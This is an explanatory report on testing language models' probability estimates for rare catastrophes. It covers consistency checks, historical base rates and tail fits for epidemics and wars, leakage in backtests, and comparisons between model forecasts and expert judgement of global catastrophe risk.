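Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a logarithmic version that is more sensitive near 0 and 100%. If a model gives an event a probability of p and its opposite a probability of q, the inconsistency is

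V = −2 ln [ √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ]

V is zero when p and q add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues count a violation when V is at least 0.01, which is roughly its value for answers of 50% and 60%. Suppose a model gives the huge epidemic a 1% chance and its absence 99.9%. The second answer implies a 0.1% chance of the epidemic, a tenth of the first, yet V is only 0.0047 and the model passes. Testers of rare scenarios need a stricter limit, or should compare the ratio of the two probabilities implied for the event.

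### Why splitting and detail raise probabilities in people

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to explain why people give higher probabilities to an event once someone lists its parts. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s is the strength of the evidence that each description brings to mind. "An epidemic kills over a million people" may make someone think only of influenza. Mentioning coronaviruses and fungi adds support that the general description didn't.

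Under this formula, the probabilities of an event and its opposite always add up to 100%. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) summarizes findings that people's probabilities also add up to about 100% for an event and its opposite, but to more than 100% for three or more possibilities that together cover every outcome. A tester who checks only opposites would therefore miss the excess.

*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains the same pattern by random noise. Suppose people estimate a probability p by recalling past cases, and in a fraction d of those cases they misremember whether the event happened. Their average estimate is then (1 − 2d)p + d, which for a rare event is roughly d too high. If they estimate four parts of the event separately, the sum of their estimates includes this error four times instead of once.

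The two accounts suggest different corrections. If noise caused the 9-point gap between 5% and 14%, then d is 3% and the underlying probability is about 2%, so even the 5% answer was too high. If support theory is right, 5% may be too low because the general question brought too few causes to mind. The gap alone can't show which account is right.

Detail can have a similar effect. In one experiment, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a former philosophy student who cares deeply about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. People make this mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, because they judge by resemblance and the longer description sounds more like Linda.

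### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Recent models seldom commit the conjunction fallacy in its simplest form. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) tested five models on 50 items and found violations on 0 to 10% of them, depending on the model. Famous puzzles are a poor test, because a model may have learned the answer. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave a model called Jev the original wording of a conjunction problem 500 times and an edited version 500 times. Jev answered the original correctly every time and the edited version incorrectly every time. Those were only two problems, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often Jev makes the mistake.

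Models do worse than people at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama asked 16 models for the chance of success in 60 situations, such as an exam, and separately for the chance of failure. The average sum of the two answers ranged from 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 117% for GLM-4.7-flash, and was above 100% for 14 of the models. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a high sum as optimism, but overestimating the chance of failure raises the sum just as much as overestimating the chance of success. The situations had plausible probabilities between 20% and 80%, so the results may not apply to rare events.

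Errors are larger for longer lists of alternatives. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with a search tool on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, along with related questions written by another model. The model's probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to a total about 22 percentage points away from 100%. For complete lists of three or more alternatives, the total was off by about 47 points.

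Averaging ten runs of each question reduced the squared error by 76% for opposites but by only 21% for the longer lists. Both accounts of human judgement predict this difference, because errors on opposites cancel on average while errors on longer lists add up. Noise may also contribute to language models' errors. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that repeated answers varied most for mid-range probabilities and least near the extremes, and linked this pattern to models of noisy human judgement.

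However, squared errors don't show whether the sums were too high or too low, so it is unclear whether splitting an event raises the total probability a model gives it, as it does with people. Andrews and Sarkar give an example of the opposite, in which a model gave an event 82% but its two parts a total of only 78%.

Models are much more consistent when they can see their earlier answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested three models on 30 groups of related questions. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, a Dutch book was possible more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in 30 for Gemma 4. Yang and colleagues found that most models in Prophet Arena were very consistent on exclusive outcomes and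 chains of implications, though the market prices in the prompt may have helped.

A planner who wants a usable set should therefore ask for all the weights at once, but a tester learns more by asking for them separately. A model that has already written 5% can use arithmetic to make the weights of the four causes add up to 5%, whether or not 5% was a sensible estimate.

The wording of the question also affects coherence. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiments on stock returns, adding a news headline made forecasts significantly less coherent, and irrelevant details could increase incoherence tenfold. Prompts for scenarios often contain pages of background, which could have the same effect.

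The newest models can be close to coherent if the prompt contains everything they need. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested the weighted-average rule on seven models with 1,590 prompts each. The problems were artificial, and records in the prompt determined the exact answer. GPT-6.1 Sol missed by 0.08 log-odds on average and Claude Opus 5.5 by 0.12. An error of 0.12 is about the difference between 5% and 5.6%. Longer reasoning didn't predict better results. Errors are probably larger in a real scenario set, because no comparable records exist for events like the next pandemic.

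### Does consistency make forecasts more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues tested whether models from 2024, including GPT-4o and o1-mini, followed ten rules for consistent probabilities. On questions from forecasting websites, o1-mini broke the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100% in 58% of cases. In 27% of cases, it gave an event a higher probability than something that must be true if the event happens.

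Models with more consistent forecasts were usually more accurate. The correlation between overall inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.62 for questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 for questions based on news articles. Consistency was a slightly better guide to accuracy than a model's error rate on a general-knowledge test, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with its Brier score.

Some rules were far more informative than others:

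| Rule | Forecasting websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite sum to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |

These correlations come from a small number of forecasters. Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship among 15 models that forecast stock returns, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Such results can help to choose between models, but they can't show which of one model's conflicting answers is right. Neither study reports the relationship for rare events alone.

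Making forecasts consistent has improved their accuracy less than the correlations might suggest. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove the guaranteed profit. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but it didn't reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

Yuan and colleagues tried several repairs on GPT-5.1's forecasts:

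| Repair | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Make the smallest changes that remove every conflict | −2.8% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own forecasts | +4.0% |
| Average ten runs of the same question | −6.6% |
| Train a smaller model to reconcile forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them | −9.3% |
| The same training without a reward for consistency | −9.7% |
| The same training without the reasoning | −2.7% |

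Training without a reward for consistency worked about as well as training with one, so the gain in accuracy seems to have come mainly from learning from outcomes and reading the reasoning. Better forecasting may lead to consistency more readily than consistency leads to better forecasting. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that training models on the outcomes of forecasting questions also reduced their violations of Paleka and colleagues' rules.

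Making the smallest changes that reconcile the weights can distort the probabilities of rare scenarios. In the epidemic example, this method raises the 5% for the whole event by 1.8 percentage points and lowers each of the four causes by the same amount. The four causes then add up to the whole event's 6.8%, but "anything else", the rarest scenario, has fallen from 2% to 0.2% without any evidence that it is less likely. Reducing all four causes by the same percentage would at least preserve their relative sizes.

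A set can also be consistent even if every weight in it is wrong. If the chance of passing each threshold in the invented set were ten times lower, the weights would be 95.5%, 2.5%, 1.2%, 0.6% and 0.2%. They would still add up to 100%, and a model could give consistent answers to every related question. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks by Paleka and colleagues.

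Forecasts can even be consistent because they don't distinguish between small probabilities. The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) raises any submitted forecast below 2% to 2%. It could give 2% to both at least 10 million deaths and at least 100 million deaths without breaking the rule that a higher threshold can't be more likely than a lower one.

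### Do models foresee how evidence would move them?

The weighted-average rule relies on conditional forecasts, which are useful for planning only if they resemble the forecasts the model would produce after the condition had been met.

Models don't always revise their forecasts in the right direction when given new evidence. Cho and Koshiyama gave five models 96 items with evidence that grew steadily stronger in one direction. Such evidence should never reverse a forecast, but it did in 27 to 47% of cases. Arithmetic is probably not the main obstacle, because Filbry and colleagues found that models with reasoning switched on could revise probabilities almost exactly when the problem supplied all the numbers. With real questions, the model has to estimate those numbers itself. Murphy found that forecasts were less accurate when each revision was calculated from the model's own estimates of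 the strength of the evidence than when the model revised its forecast directly.

Models are also poor at predicting what their own forecasts will disagree about. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) define a crux as a question on which a model's repeated forecasts of the same event disagree, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. They asked models to name the cruxes in advance, then compared several finished forecasts to find the actual ones. They grouped the questions from both lists by meaning and counted the groups that contained questions from both.

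| | Groups with questions from both lists | If the researchers shuffled the labels at random |
|---|---|---|
| 59 college basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| 15 events on Metaculus | 39.9% | 70.9% |

The overlap was well below chance in both cases. The basketball result is more convincing because the model read the same scouting reports before naming the cruxes as it did before forecasting. For the Metaculus events, it named the cruxes without seeing the search results it used to forecast. Asking for more specific cruxes narrowed the basketball gap by about a third.

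Even so, this is only indirect evidence about how new information would change a forecast. For the question of whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, one predicted crux was whether it would keep enough cash. If every forecast assumed that it would, cash would not count as a crux, although news of a shortage might change all the forecasts. The forecasts also came mostly from small models, and the study counted trivial and decisive cruxes equally.

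*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of real news instead. Eight models named questions that would resolve within a 30-day period and might shift the price of a larger question on a prediction market. Over 293 larger questions, the best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for randomly chosen moments. These scores are roughly equivalent to moving a price from 50% to 57% and from 50% to 55%, respectively. The models' questions were therefore somewhat informative, but the test used the market's reactions rather than the models' own.

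A tester could check the conditional forecasts in a scenario set more directly. In one conversation, the tester would ask the model for the chance of over 10 million deaths if researchers discovered a new virus that spreads easily between people. In another, the tester would give the model a short report of that discovery, with no other new details, and ask for the chance of over 10 million deaths. If the model gives 11% in the first conversation but 3% or 40% in the second, planners can't rely on its conditional forecast to decide how far such a discovery should change their plans.

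## Can history serve as a check when the model has already read it?

Comparing the weights in a set with past events can show roughly whether they are at the right level, which consistency checks can't do, and it takes hours instead of decades. But the tester has to make several choices, and for a rare event each one can change the answer severalfold.

### From a list of epidemics to a ten-year chance

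The invented set from the first section gives a 2% chance that the worst new epidemic of the next ten years kills over 10 million people. Cirillo and Taleb's list of 72 epidemics since 429 BC is a convenient record to compare this with. The list includes new outbreaks of old diseases such as cholera and measles, so "new" has to mean a new outbreak, not a new pathogen.

The tester also has to decide how to count deaths. The list dates from April 2020 and records 133,500 deaths from COVID-19. Governments have since reported about 7 million, which would still put the pandemic below the threshold. The World Health Organization estimates about 15 million excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected in normal years) for 2020 and 2021 alone, which would put it above.

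If we use excess deaths, three epidemics that began since 1900 have killed over 10 million people: the 1918 influenza, HIV and COVID-19. (A plague pandemic killed about 18 million, many of them after 1900, but it began in 1855.) Three epidemics in the 126 years from 1900 to 2025 is 0.238 per decade. If they arrive independently and at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process, the chance of at least one in ten years is

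1 − e^(−0.238) = 21%

This figure is very uncertain because it rests on only three epidemics. The 95% confidence interval for the expected number in 126 years is 0.62 to 8.77, which gives a ten-year chance between 5% and 50%. Even 5% is more than twice the 2% weight in the set. If 2% were correct, the chance of three or more such epidemics in 126 years would be about 0.2%.

Other reference classes give quite different answers:

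| Epidemics with over 10 million deaths | Number | Years | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began since 1900 | 3 | 126 | 21% |
| Began since 1900 and killed 10 million within ten years | 2 | 126 | 15% |
| Began since 1500 | 4 | 526 | 7% |
| Began since 1500, deaths scaled to today's population | 9 | 526 | 16% |
| Began since 429 BC | 6 | 2,454 | 2.4% |
| Began since 429 BC, deaths scaled to today's population | 15 | 2,454 | 6% |

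The second row leaves out HIV, which spread unnoticed for decades and passed 10 million deaths well over ten years after doctors first described AIDS in 1981. That row arguably fits the question best, because a slow epidemic that starts tomorrow might not kill 10 million people within the ten years.

When the Plague of Justinian began in 541, the world had only about 213 million people, so an epidemic had to kill nearly 5% of them to reach 10 million deaths. Today it would have to kill about 0.12%. Scaling corrects for this difference, although it assumes that deaths rise in proportion to population. Someone who used the whole list without scaling would get 2.4% and conclude that the model was about right.

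Missing records have a limited effect on the estimate. The list has only 12 epidemics from the 19 centuries before 1500 and 60 from the five centuries since, so it must omit many early ones. It is less likely to omit the largest. Even if it omits half of the epidemics that killed over 10 million people before 1500, the unscaled chance for the whole period would rise only from 2.4% to 3.2%.

The figures since 1900 have the opposite weakness, because anyone who picks 1900 as a starting year today knows that the deadliest influenza on record came soon afterwards. Medicine has also improved since 1918 and travel has become much faster, and nobody knows how these changes affect the risk overall, so 21% is not a safe estimate. But every row in the table is above 2%, most by a factor of three or more, so the weight in the set is probably too low.

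### Comparing the whole curve

The tester can repeat the count for each threshold in the set, using epidemics that began since 1900.

| Deaths | Epidemics | Chance in ten years (95% range) | Invented set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | 10 | 55% (32–77%) | 45% |
| Over 100,000 | 7 | 43% (20–68%) | 20% |
| Over 1 million | 5 | 33% (12–60%) | 8% |
| Over 10 million | 3 | 21% (5–50%) | 2% |

The set is close to the record at the lowest threshold but about ten times too low at the highest. The tail therefore has the wrong shape, and multiplying every weight above 10,000 deaths by the same number wouldn't fix it. The list probably omits some epidemics that killed 10,000 to 100,000 people. If so, the set is also too low at the lowest threshold, and the true curve is somewhat steeper than the table suggests.

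### Fitting the tail

Counting stops being useful at thresholds that only one epidemic has passed, or none. To go further, statisticians fit a curve to the largest cases and extend it. The usual choice is the generalized Pareto distribution, which describes how far a quantity goes once it has passed a threshold u:

P(X > x, given X > u) = [1 + ξ(x − u)/β]^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ (xi) sets how fat the tail is. For very large x, the formula becomes a power law with a tail exponent of 1/ξ. This curve is used because a 1970s theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan shows that, for a large class of distributions, it approximates the part above a high enough threshold.

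The statistician picks a threshold, discards everything below it, and finds the values of ξ and β that make the remaining data most probable. A low threshold includes ordinary epidemics that may follow a different pattern, while a high threshold leaves too few cases to fit. Cirillo and Taleb chose 200,000 deaths, which about 35% of their epidemics exceeded, and estimated a ξ of 1.62 and a β of about 1.17 million.

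With these values, the chance that an epidemic which has passed 200,000 deaths also passes 10 million is

[1 + 1.62 × 9.8/1.17]^(−1/1.62) = 19%

Seven epidemics since 1900 have each killed more than 200,000 people, a rate of 0.56 per decade. The fitted share of such epidemics that pass 10 million deaths is 19%, which gives 0.107 per decade, or a 10% chance of at least one in ten years. This is half the figure from direct counting, because three of the seven passed 10 million, more than the fit implies. With so few cases, luck could easily explain the difference.

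The same method gives a 2.6% chance of an epidemic that kills over 100 million people, so a weight of 2% would be about right if the set's threshold were ten times higher.

These figures depend on ξ, which is uncertain. Its standard error is 0.52, so the tail exponent could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.7. Far out in the tail, an epidemic that exceeds a given death toll would have a 42% chance of exceeding ten times that toll at the low end of this range, and a 2% chance at the high end. Cirillo and Taleb tested whether bad records could explain the fat tail by changing each death toll by up to 20% and, separately, by removing up to seven epidemics at random, 10,000 times each. The estimate of ξ stayed above 1 in every run, so a few wrong numbers are unlikely to be the explanation, but the tests don't remove the uncertainty that comes from having so few large epidemics.

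Since no epidemic can kill more than the world's population, they also stretched the scale before fitting so that this limit corresponded to infinity, then converted the results back. For epidemics with over 200,000 deaths, this gives an average of 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the data. The fitted average is higher because it accounts for possible disasters larger than any on the list.

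Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a log-normal curve to the same 72 epidemics. Over the full range of sizes it fits significantly better than a power law, and among the 21 largest epidemics the data can't separate the two. The choice decides whether the average is finite, but for a scenario set it matters much less, as we can see by calculating the share of listed epidemics that each curve puts above a threshold:

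| Deaths | Generalized Pareto | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 million | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| Over 100 million | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Over 1 billion | 0.38% | 0.25% |

A tester can therefore use either curve up to 100 million deaths. Above that, no epidemic on the list is large enough to show which curve fits better.

Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that an epidemic's growth rate can have a thin tail even though its death toll has a fat one. If deaths equal L × e^R, where L is a minimum size and the total growth R is exponentially distributed with mean 1/a, then the probability of more than x deaths is (x/L)^(−a), a power law. A model that is slightly overconfident about growth can therefore be far too confident about deaths.

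### A rate that changes over time

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a longer list of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They measured intensity (deaths per year as a share of the world's population) and estimated a ξ of 1.40. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and drugs had begun to change how epidemics end.

They also stopped assuming that epidemics occur at a constant rate. In their data, the shape of the tail stayed the same over the centuries, but the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. At the rate around 1918, an epidemic as intense as that year's influenza would occur once every 91 years on average. At the rate from 2000 to 2019, it would occur once every 400 years, which is a 2.5% chance in ten years. Such an epidemic would kill about 47 million people a year today.

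They estimate an average wait of 59 years for an epidemic as intense as COVID-19, based on reported deaths up to mid-2021, or a 16% chance in ten years. An epidemic that killed 10 million people over three years would be slightly more intense, with a ten-year chance of roughly 14% on their curve. This is within the range from the simple counts and again well above 2%.

Marani and colleagues' best-known figure is a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in one's lifetime. That figure is for a pandemic with eight times as many deaths, the toll they assume COVID-19 would have had without lockdowns and other controls. For the pandemic as it actually happened, an average wait of 59 years implies a chance of about 82% over a 100-year life. A model that has read only the summary could easily attach the 38% to the wrong event.

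Their margins of error are also too narrow. The 95% range of 332 to 489 years for a repeat of 1918 comes from varying each recorded intensity by up to 50%, and doesn't account for the possibility that a different set of epidemics could have occurred. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that pandemics killing most of humanity would occur less than 12,000 years apart on average if a vaccine took a year. That implies a chance of at least 0.08% per decade, but it depends on extending the curve to about a hundred times the highest intensity on record.

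### Wars, and whether they have become rarer

War deaths have a similarly fat tail. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Death tolls above about 7,000 fit a power law with an exponent of 0.53. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) used 565 conflicts since the year 1, including civil wars and mass killings by dictatorships, and counted civilians as well as soldiers. Its estimates imply an exponent of about 0.67.

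The table converts their average waiting times to ten-year chances by assuming a constant rate.

| Event | Source | Average wait | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War (16.6 million) | Clauset | 161 years | 6% |
| A conflict with over 10 million deaths | Cirillo and Taleb | 133 years | 7% |
| The same, deaths scaled to today's population | Cirillo and Taleb | 52 years | 17% |

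Some of the conflicts in the longer list count as single events partly because historians grouped them that way. "The Mongol invasions", for example, combines more than a century of separate campaigns into one enormous event. Splitting such events into shorter ones would change the count, and Cirillo and Taleb admit that any maximum length, such as 25 years, would be arbitrary.

Researchers disagree about whether large wars have become less likely since the Second World War. Clauset counted 19 wars with over 26,625 battle deaths between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only 5 between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated histories in which the risk never changed, and 62% of them had a stretch at least as long and peaceful as the one after 1940. He calculates that the current pattern would have to last about another 100 years before it became convincing evidence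 of a change.

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, reached a different conclusion by analysing wars of all sizes instead of only the largest. They found evidence that the distribution had changed, most likely around 1950. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) builds on this result and estimates the date of the change from battle deaths and how often the word "anti-war" appears in books. It assumes that both changed at the same time, so it doesn't provide independent evidence that war became less deadly.

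How researchers measure war also affects the answer. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds a fall in the risk of dying in battle, but only after dividing deaths by world population. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, even if wars haven't changed.

The two sides imply similar probabilities for a tester to use. Clauset accepts that a moderate change could have gone undetected. If the rate of large wars has halved, and the largest wars have become rarer in the same proportion, the ten-year chance of another war on the scale of the Second World War falls from 6% to about 3%. A model's estimate of 4% would be compatible with either view, while 0.3% would need a good justification. But Clauset's data end in 2003, and neither view takes account of what has happened since.

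### When nothing has happened yet

Some of the most important scenarios have no precedent. As with forecast questions, if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, its rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the chance of seeing no events is about e^(−3), or 5%.

In the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, no two countries have fought a nuclear war. The 95% upper bound on the probability of one is therefore about 3/77, or 3.9% a year, which is 32% over ten years. A model could assign a ten-year probability of 0.5% or 25% without contradicting this record. The absence of an event rules out only very high probabilities, and it can't rule out even those if the event would have left no one to record it.

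Zero is not a sensible estimate either. One common rule, named after the mathematician Laplace, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so an event that has not happened in n trials gets a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next one. For nuclear war, this is 1.3% if each trial is a year. Over ten years that comes to about 12%, compared with 10% if each trial is a decade, so the estimate depends partly on an arbitrary choice of unit. For unprecedented events, testers learn more by breaking the scenario into steps that have happened before, such as crises between nuclear powers, and checking the base rate of each step.

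### Replaying the past

A model's training data may include every list of epidemics and wars above. That helps when it forecasts the next decade, because a model that ignored COVID-19 would forecast less well. It is a problem when testers want to use past events as a check. They might want to measure how much weight a model would have given a pandemic in a set of scenarios written in December 2019, but a model trained on later text has the outcome in its training data.

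Leakage occurs when information about an outcome reaches a model that is supposed to be forecasting it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens.

The most obvious is through training data. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model, but it is meant to warn users about stale information, and some later text can still get in. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing of any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly gave the date as 15 November. (It might have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.)

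Search engines also leak later information, even when the tester limits results to pages from before a certain date. Websites update old pages without changing the date. One page dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. The ranking of results can also reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and asked only for pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only after the pandemic began. This leakage is especially harmful in tests of extreme events, because obscure early signs of a disaster become easy to find once it has happened.

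The choice of questions can also reveal answers. One set of past questions asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. If someone can already grade that question in 2024, the answer must be yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another set were trivial for the same reason.

Questions written from old news reports are worse because they can be about events that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. One was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit in early November 2024. A well-calibrated model should give such an event a tiny probability, but in a set of questions based on news, many such events have happened. The model would then seem to underestimate rare events because of how the questions were chosen. Researchers sometimes add altered versions of the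 questions with the opposite answer, but the share of events that happen then depends on how many they add.

Grading errors also make rare events look more common than they are. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% for a system that looks up outcomes automatically. If it marks 1% of the events that didn't happen as having happened, events with a true chance of 0.1% will appear to occur about 1.1% of the time, eleven times the true rate.

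### How much do models remember?

Results in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) suggest how much memory can inflate measured accuracy. Douven asked 15 models for the probabilities of events from a prediction market. On the main set of questions, many of which had resolved before some models' training cutoffs, the leading commercial models had a 35.8% advantage in accuracy over small models that run on an ordinary computer. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, the advantage was only 8.9%. The two sets contained different questions, so memory may not explain the whole drop, but a ranking based on old questions would have been badly misleading.

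Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably work. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) test this in *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper. They tell a model that today is 15 May 2005, give it the current US interest rate, growth and inflation, and ask it to forecast the interest rate a year later without using anything it knows about the world after May 2002. They then repeat the request with the same figures but say that today is 15 February 2030. A model that follows the instruction has the same information both times, so its forecasts should have the same distribution.

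Three open-weight models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, all failed this test, which covered interest rates, inflation and growth. In one reply to the 2005 prompt, Kimi-K2 reasoned from the rate rises of the 1990s and predicted 5.0%, the rate the Federal Reserve had set by the forecast date. One correct answer proves little, but it shows why a tester can't rely on a model's explanation to tell whether the model remembered the answer.

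Forecasts for November 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis, also differed clearly between the real and fake dates. One would expect this if models remember disasters particularly well, and it suggests that replays are least trustworthy for the extreme events testers care about most.

A second version of the test moves the knowledge limit up to the forecast date. The forecasts can then also differ because of context, since the model knows far more about the world of 2005 than about that of 2030. The models failed this version too. Eliseev and Seleznev warn that neither passing nor failing is conclusive, because a model could fail because it treats 2030 differently for some other reason, or pass because two errors cancel. They checked the first possibility by comparing forecasts for different future dates, and found much smaller differences.

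Testers could adapt the method to scenario weights. For example, they could describe the first reports of an unexplained pneumonia in a large city and ask the model for the chance of over 10 million deaths. They would ask once with the real place and date, and once with an invented place and a date in 2031. If the model gives 30% for the real case and 1% for the disguised one, its answer to the real case probably comes from memory. Famous events are hard to disguise, however, and a model may recognize COVID-19 from the symptoms alone.

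Memory may also make forecasts worse. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) tested how well four leading models recalled the outcomes of 1,300 prediction-market questions from 2023 and 2024. Their average recall scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.87 out of 1, depending on the model and the subject. The models forecast worst on questions similar to past ones that they had confidently misremembered. Their accuracy fell much less when they had no memory of similar questions. The study can't show that false memories caused the bad forecasts, because a lack of training data on a subject could cause both. Still, the results suggest that a test on past events can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

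### What could a clean test show about extremes?

The safest remedy is to ask only about events after the model's release. Information about the outcomes can then reach the model only by accident, such as when a developer adds news to its standing instructions. This method suits small, frequent events such as bankruptcies, but it is far too slow for pandemics and large wars, and developers will have replaced the model many times within a decade.

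A frozen search archive keeps a model from looking up the outcome, but not from remembering it from training. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) saved about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. It replayed questions from the prediction market Polymarket and let models read only what users had posted before a set date, usually the day before the market closed. All nine models were older than the events, so they could not have learned the outcomes in training. Access to the archive improved Brier scores for eight of them, by as much as 23%, but made forecasts worse where users had only speculated.

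HINDCAST can't show whether small probabilities are calibrated. Ye and colleagues started from 3,427 markets, 83% of which resolved as "no", but selected 216 with almost equal numbers of each answer. This selection multiplies the odds of "yes" by almost five, so an event with a true chance of 2% would appear to happen about 9% of the time. They also kept only questions for which a language model found strong evidence in the archive, scored by how well it supported the actual outcome. Events that nobody on Reddit saw coming are unlikely to pass this filter. A test of small probabilities would need to keep the original mix of answers and include events that no one had discussed.

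To keep models from learning about older events in training, researchers can train them only on text from before a chosen date. Ye and colleagues cite two such projects from 2026, one that trains a separate model for each year and one that uses a single cutoff date. Eliseev and Seleznev discuss a similar series from 2025, but note that all the models of this kind they know of are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones. Poor calibration in such a small model would be weak evidence that a leading model is poorly calibrated.

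If larger versions become affordable, they could provide the closest thing to a real test of ten-year scenario sets. Suppose researchers trained one model on text up to 1900, another up to 1910, and so on, and asked each for the chance of an epidemic with over 10 million deaths in the next ten years. By 2020 they would have 12 outcomes, with three such epidemics if they date HIV to the 1920s. That would be enough to reject a constant forecast of 2%, but not one of 10%, because at that rate three or more of the 12 decades would have such an epidemic 11% of the time.

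Using many starting dates also avoids the forecaster's dilemma, because a model that always predicts a pandemic would do well in a replay starting in 2019 but poorly in replays from most other dates. The texts could still leak information about later events, because libraries are more likely to have preserved and digitized documents that those events made interesting. Even if a model is trained only on text from before 1914, that text might contain more about Sarajevo than a well-informed person read at the time.

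Simulated worlds, such as the games in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoid leakage altogether. Tests in them can show that a model mishandles small probabilities in general, but they can't show whether 2% is the right probability for a pandemic.

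## How do models' tail estimates compare with expert judgement?

Some extreme scenarios have no historical frequency to check against, so testers compare a model's probabilities with experts' estimates instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) allows this comparison for the death of at least a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people. It introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website that publishes language models' forecasts of global catastrophes. AIRO uses the four highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, limited to one per model family. At its launch in September 2026, these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches every week and submits its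 probabilities with a short rationale. The headline forecast is the unweighted median of the four models' probabilities.

The table compares AIRO's forecasts from 10 September 2026 with the median answers of the institute's expert panel, which answered similar questions in May and June.

| Catastrophe | Any cause: models | Any cause: experts | Caused by AI: models | Caused by AI: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
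| Within 12 months | 0.04% | – | 0.01% | – |
| By 2030 | 1.1% | – | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 19% | 10% | 12.3% | 5% |

By 2050, the models' figure is twice the experts' for a catastrophe from any cause and three times the experts' for one caused by AI. Almost all of the gap concerns AI. Subtracting the AI figure from the total leaves 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts. (This is only approximate, because the two medians can come from different forecasters.)

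The models may expect faster progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports the experts' forecasts under two scenarios. The median expert puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 5% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. The second figure is close to the models' 6%. The models also answered three months later than the experts, with access to the latest news. The questions may have differed slightly too, since the panel's version requires the deaths to occur within a five-year period, a limit that doesn't appear in the institute's summary of AIRO.

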